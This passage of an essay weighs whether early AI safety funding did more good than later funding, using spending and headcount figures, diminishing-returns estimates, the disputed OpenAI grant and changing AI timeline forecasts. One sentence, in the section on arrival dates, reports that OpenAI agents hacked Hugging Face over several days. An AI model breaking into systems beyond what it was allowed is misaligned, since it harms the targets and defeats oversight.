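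With their preferred inputs, the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of its capital each year, whereas they thought the community was spending at most 3%. The highest rate applied when safety was hard and the median arrival date was 2030. With the same difficulty and a median of 2050, the rate fell to roughly 5% to 7%. The best schedule was generally only 5% to 15% better than keeping the capital constant by spending just each year's investment growth.

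The model describes a community with $4 billion rather than a field with two small institutes, so it cannot show what a donor should have done in 2014. Research by people outside the community could also make early spending redundant, but Cook and Corlouer admitted that their model handled such research poorly, and they considered this particularly important for long timelines.

### Short and long timelines in 2026

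Whether to concentrate on scenarios in which AI arrives early remained an open question even after people came to expect AI much sooner. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines leverage as a strategy's expected impact if a given scenario happens, which is roughly Cotton-Barratt's comparison without the scenario's probability.

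Work aimed at short timelines has the advantage he identified, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. Forethought also thinks an AI takeover is more likely if timelines are short, which leaves more risk to reduce. On longer timelines, the community has more time to recruit people, invest money and improve its understanding, but governments and other funders also have more time to solve the problem without its help.

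Forethought added a factor that the 2015 models had left out. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. Two of its researchers separately estimated how good that future would be in each scenario, considering dangers such as extreme concentration of power, war and engineered pandemics. Both estimated that it would be best in the 2035 scenario. For 2027 to be the better target, a person would have to be able to reduce takeover risk by 29% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one by one researcher's estimates, or 54% more by the other's.

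Forethought thought experienced researchers and policymakers who could start immediately might well meet that condition. Funders probably would not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before 2027, with little time to train people or start organisations. With more time, funders might even pay for large amounts of AI labour on safety research. For preventing takeover, Forethought therefore favoured focusing direct work on the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year range of timelines and funding on the longer end. For other ways of improving the future, it favoured focusing on timelines of more than ten years.

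The two researchers' figures were very uncertain. On a scale from 0 to 1, one valued the 2035 future at 0.27 and the other at 0.068. They said they could easily have ranked short timelines first if they had made the estimates on a different day. The distinction between labour and money is more persuasive, since it depends on a practical limit that would remain even if the estimates changed. It is less relevant to 2014, when the whole field spent under $2 million and a donor did not have to find uses for billions.

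Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 in *Broad Timelines*. His median date for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. He argued that people should plan for that whole range instead of a single date. He thought governments and society at large were doing too little to prepare for early arrival, but that people already working on AI risk might be doing too little to prepare for later arrival.

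Ord gave the example of a book that needs five years to have an effect. If there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its value. Founding a research field or training students can take just as long, and the eventual gain can be many times larger than this loss. He guessed that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, it would still be their best option about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

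Ord also accepted a version of the argument from neglectedness. He wrote that AI safety and governance were probably more neglected at the time than they would be later, which multiplied the value of doing direct work early. In some cases, he thought, this mattered more than the chance that a long project would finish too late. His position had therefore moved some way towards Cotton-Barratt's since 2014, though he still defended slow work such as building fields and institutions.

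In an interview published in August, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord considered a less favourable case. A five-year project might lose half its expected value because AI could arrive first, but it would still be the better choice if it otherwise had ten times the impact of a quick one. He wanted the community as a whole to cover every plausible arrival date, with each person specialising in the period where they could do most. He also thought people gave too much weight to the regret they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt had worried about people who would feel foolish if they prepared for AI and it did not come.

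## What does the field's growth since 2016 show about the argument?

Early donors to AI safety expected much larger funders to follow, and they were right. The whole field spent $1.75 million in 2014, while a single funder expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It is much harder to tell whether the early dollars did hundreds of times as much good as the later ones, or whether all of them did good.

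### Money and people

Writing for 80,000 Hours, Hilton estimated that about $50 million went towards reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, and that around 300 people were working directly on the problem in 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of about 100 to 1,500. The count excluded people who were still training for the work and people who only wrote about it.

A later 80,000 Hours profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on AI safety, with about 600 doing technical work and 500 working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical questions. The count covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so it leaves out researchers who do similar work under other names. 80,000 Hours guessed that a few thousand people were working on major AI risks.

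The clearest recent funding figures come from one donor, Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building. These figures exclude spending by other donors, governments and AI companies' own safety teams, but include grants that will pay out over several years.

| Year | Money | People | What the figures cover |
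|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | No count | Spending at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Fewer than 100 (early 2017) | Organisations working explicitly on the risk |
| 2020 | About $50 million | About 300 (2022) | Direct work on the worst risks |
| 2024 | $168 million | No count | Coefficient Giving's commitments |
| 2025 | $351 million | 1,100, or perhaps a few thousand | Coefficient Giving's commitments; people across the field |
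| 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected) | No count | Coefficient Giving's commitments |

Funding grew faster than the number of people. By 2025, the field had at least eleven times as many people as Wiblin estimated in 2017, while Coefficient Giving's commitments alone were 35 times his estimate of the whole field's budget. Part of the extra money pays for higher salaries and more computing power, so the value of one more researcher has probably fallen less than the value of one more dollar.

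### What the logarithmic rule implies

The next table shows how many times more a dollar was worth in 2014 than later, under the logarithmic rule and the two gentler curves. The last row uses cumulative spending since the start of 2014, which comes to about $1.9 billion by the end of 2026 if spending grew steadily between the years with known figures.

| Comparison | Logarithmic | Square root | Exponent of 0.375 |
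|---|---|---|---|
| Annual spending, 2014 and 2020 | 29 times | 5.3 times | 3.5 times |
| Annual spending, 2014 and 2025 | 200 times | 14 times | 7.3 times |
| Annual spending, 2014 and 2026 | 570 times | 24 times | 11 times |
| Cumulative spending, end of 2014 and end of 2026 | 1,100 times | 33 times | 14 times |

These ratios follow from the assumed curves, so they are not evidence for any of those curves. They also leave out what people will spend before they need a solution.

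By the same reasoning, a dollar given in 2026 can also look early. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked Coefficient Giving's next wave of money, about $40 billion a year, to two companies' stock market listings. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, annual spending in the field would rise about fivefold, and under the logarithmic rule a dollar given before the rise would be worth about five times as much as one given after it. Coefficient Giving also argues that money in 2026 is worth more than money in two years, but on the grounds that organisations need time to hire, expand and plan, which does not depend on diminishing returns.

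A total for the whole field also hides parts that are still tiny. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, 80,000 Hours co-founder Todd estimates that about 1,000 people research how to align and control AI, while only tens of people focus on preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. If 50 people work on the second problem, the logarithmic rule implies that a newcomer there is worth 20 times as much as one in alignment and control, provided the two problems are equally large and tractable. Todd also asks which "weirder" problems might now be where AI safety was in 2015.

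### What would count as evidence?

A direct test of the argument would compare how much each dollar reduced the risk of catastrophe in 2014 and in 2025. Nobody can measure that risk, so any test has to use a stand-in.

Published research is the easiest output to count. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified papers at leading machine learning conferences and three ethics venues, and found 34 AI safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The count rose 38-fold while the available spending figures rose about sevenfold. The number of papers went from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024 and then more than doubled in 2025, whereas under Cotton-Barratt's rule, output should rise in a straight line while resources grow exponentially.

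Measured by the number of papers, returns increased, but that number is a poor measure of progress. Rescher's law concerned first-rate discoveries, and a count of papers gives a minor result the same weight as a major one. The spending figures also leave out the costs of the companies and universities that employ many of the authors.

Another possible sign is the quality of the grants funders can still find. Coefficient Giving reports that it sees more promising projects than people to work on them, and it expects to keep turning down some good proposals. This is some evidence against a steep decline, since an experienced funder might struggle to find good projects if the value of a dollar had fallen 200-fold since 2014. But Coefficient Giving also believes that transformative AI may be only a few years away, which makes it value all safety work more highly. A project today could therefore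 look better to it than an early one did, even if the new project removes a smaller share of the risk.

The growth of the field is much easier to track than its effect on the risk. In *Potential risks from advanced AI*, Dewey acknowledged that growing the field might be the wrong strategy, but valued having something to measure. So even impressive growth doesn't show that early funding has made anyone safer.

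### What early grants led to

The earliest groups strongly influenced how people discuss the problem. Campos and Schiff observe that researchers still use ideas that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute emphasised, such as alignment and corrigibility (roughly, whether people can correct an AI system without it resisting). They see the same influence in policy, citing the creation of a US AI Safety Institute. Both organisations were small, so their influence supports Soares's claim that a small early group could shape the questions of a whole field.

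Their technical research has a weaker record. According to AI Impacts, the field in 2014 was split about evenly between broad strategy at Oxford and a MIRI research agenda that paid little attention to deep learning. Companies then used deep learning to build the systems that most safety researchers now study, so roughly half of the earliest effort went into an agenda that did not focus on the kind of AI that arrived. Ord had called this kind of loss nearsightedness. Some of the agenda's results may still prove useful, since nobody yet knows how to make much more capable systems safe.

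Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)* records that the funder gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research, and then $3.75 million over three years.

The 2015 Future of Life Institute grants are also hard to assess, even for people who helped choose them. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, sat on the review panel. Open Philanthropy later believed he had helped four winning projects through the first round and thought his presence was probably beneficial, but it had no confident view of what those projects were likely to achieve.

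Influence is easier to trace through careers than through research ideas. Todd gives the example of Neel Nanda, who as a mathematics undergraduate expected to go into finance or take a master's degree. 80,000 Hours introduced him to AI safety researchers and helped him find internships. He went on to lead a Google DeepMind team that studies how AI models work internally, and he has mentored many newer researchers. Todd reports that many others whom 80,000 Hours advised before 2020 now lead teams working on AI risk.

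This is how field-building is supposed to work, with a few hours of advice leading to years of research by several people. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the advice. Nanda might have found the field a year later, or someone else might have built a similar team. Such stories also come from organisations that have good reason to remember their successes. Few people would think to write about a student who trained for three years and then left the field.

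The 2015 grant round offers a fairer test. Most applicants were turned down, so researchers could compare the later work of those who narrowly won and those who narrowly lost. This would show whether the grants changed careers and research, but not whether they reduced the risk from AI.

### How much of the growth did early work cause?

The value of early work depends heavily on how much later work it led to. The field spent about $5 million in 2014 and 2015. If each of those dollars led to $100 of later spending, the work of those two years would account for about a quarter of the $1.9 billion spent by the end of 2026.

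That condition is demanding, but it could have been met. The reception of Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference helped to change Karnofsky's mind about AI risk, and the organisation he led became one of the field's largest funders. Those events could account for a very large share of later spending if he would otherwise have ignored AI risk for good, but they account for much less if he would have reached the same view a few years later.

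Much of the growth also had other causes. *Whose Safety?* dates the sharpest rise in papers to between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT made advanced AI famous. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* links several donations to MIRI in 2017 to high cryptocurrency prices. The first donors deserve less credit for growth that came from such events.

### Did extra work do more good than harm?

The case for early funding assumed that extra work would help on balance, but Karnofsky warned in his 2016 post for GiveWell's Open Philanthropy Project that it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good. Publicity might lead to exaggerated media coverage and then premature regulation, which could turn AI researchers against the subject. Promoting research that leading scientists thought misguided could also make them take the risks less seriously.

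His examples did not include making AI arrive sooner, which later became the most serious criticism of the early field. He expected AI progress to be good for the world overall and listed slower development as a possible downside of regulation.

MIRI provided an early link between AI safety and AI development. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor at the time. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, the first company with the stated aim of building AI that could match people at every cognitive task.

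Safety research can also speed up AI development by making products better. 80,000 Hours lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among its technical approaches to safety. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. Developers use this method on most leading models, and it makes the models better behaved and more useful to customers. Critics have argued that such research accelerated AI development by making AI easier to sell. But companies had strong commercial reasons to develop something similar anyway, so safety researchers probably deserve less blame for the acceleration and less credit for the better behaviour.

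### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes the most disputed early grant, which gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. That was more than four times what the whole field had spent in 2016. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that worked mostly on making AI more capable. Under the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, took on oversight of its safety and governance work.

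Neglectedness had little to do with Open Philanthropy's decision to fund OpenAI, which had other large sources of money. Open Philanthropy based its case on the partnership rather than on what the money would buy. It reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. A board seat was a way to encourage safety research there and make such work more respectable elsewhere.

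The two organisations also had personal ties. Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed this, but its independence would have been easier to trust if these advisers had not worked for the recipient.

Critics in effective altruism argued that the grant endorsed OpenAI and so encouraged talented people to join it, and that even a small contribution to a race between AI companies could outweigh the grant's benefits. One defender of the grant guessed that people with effective altruist motives working at OpenAI had made advanced AI arrive six months to three years sooner. He still thought their presence was probably good on balance, because they gained influence and did safety work. He also doubted that the grant had brought most of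 them there.

Karnofsky later replied in an interview that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare, but that other considerations mattered too. He thought OpenAI was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also distinguished OpenAI's effect from that of the grant, which had given Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions.

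OpenAI's later history can support either side. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that OpenAI created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019, briefly removed its chief executive in 2023 and became a public benefit corporation in 2025. The nonprofit kept a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion by March 2026. It gave away only $7.6 million in 2024 but planned to give at least $1 billion in 2026, partly for work on AI risks. That money could pay for a lot of safety research, but it exists because OpenAI became a leader in the race that critics feared.

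The same funders later faced a similar trade-off with Anthropic, another developer of advanced AI. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna provided most of Open Philanthropy's money, invested in the company's $124 million funding round in 2021. The couple's stake grew to an estimated $500 million, and they moved it into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large return would go to philanthropy. That amount is more than 40 times what the whole AI safety field spent from 2014 to 2016.

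Bringing advanced AI forward slightly can cancel a lot of early safety work because the field is so much larger in its later years. Suppose advanced AI arrives while the field is spending $1 billion a year, and early work has no effect on the field's later growth. Bringing AI forward by a year then removes $1 billion of safety work, so $1 million of early safety research removes more safety work than it adds if it brings AI forward by more than about nine hours. For the $30 million grant to OpenAI, the break-even point is about 11 days, even if OpenAI had spent all of it on safety.

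This calculation probably overstates the harm. Much of the later spending was a response to progress in AI, so if that progress had come sooner, the spending might have too. But the calculation shows that a project could add to a neglected field, achieve its goals and still do more harm than good, so the premise that extra work helps needed more support than it received.

### Arrival dates in hindsight

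The survey that Ord cited in 2014 had a median forecast of 2040 for human-level AI, but many forecasts have since moved earlier. Todd reports that the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from 50 years away in 2020 to five, which implies a date around 2030. By then, AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and beaten almost all human experts in coding competitions. Coefficient Giving notes that in 2026 OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days.

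A date around 2030 falls within the period that Cotton-Barratt called "soon". The median estimate he collected in 2015 put the chance of arrival in that period at only about 18%, leaving aside arrival after 70 years. He was therefore right to argue that people should prepare for early arrival even if they thought it unlikely. But not everyone's forecast moved so far. In 2026, Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, only two years earlier than the survey's median for human-level AI.

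Early direct work is more valuable if the solution is needed sooner, because less work will be done after it. Suppose the field spends $1 billion a year after 2026. Total spending would reach about $5.9 billion by the end of 2030 and $15.9 billion by the end of 2040. Under the logarithmic rule, each dollar is worth 2.7 times as much if people need the solution by the end of 2030 rather than 2040. If spending instead grows by 20% a year, each dollar is worth almost nine times as much.

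Even with the earlier date, the $1.75 million spent in 2014 would be only about 0.03% of the total. The field grew so quickly that even shorter timelines would leave the first researchers little advantage in direct work. Any large advantage has to come from the later work they made possible.

### A researcher's value in 2026

Hazem's 2026 calculator still uses the logarithmic rule, and the default setting is that each doubling of total research effort removes 5% of the risk. A student who graduates in 2029 and works until the expected arrival of human-level AI contributes about 1.7 researcher-years, after a discount for inexperience, to a field total of roughly 15,000.

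That is about 0.00016 of a doubling. The work removes around one part in 120,000 of the risk, before adjusting for the chance that someone equally good would have taken the job. If the total were only 100 researcher-years, the same work would remove about one part in 820, or about 150 times as much.

Hazem nevertheless valued the later researcher at more than $5 million a year in donations to GiveWell's recommended charities. The case now depends on the size of the risk and the number of future people at stake (about 90 billion in the calculator) rather than on the field being tiny.

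One of those inputs was badly wrong. Hazem had attributed a 0.75% estimate of the risk of catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose actual 2022 estimate was 25%. Hazem acknowledged the error, warned that other figures were probably wrong too, and endorsed the result only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The correct figure is 33 times higher, which would offset about five doublings in the size of the field.

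Hazem's calculator, like the Global Priorities Project's, leaves out possible harm. When a reader objected, Hazem suggested adding a 10% chance that each doubling would raise the risk instead of lowering it. The reader thought adjusting the formula missed the point, and that nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of why past safety work had done harm and how to avoid repeating it.
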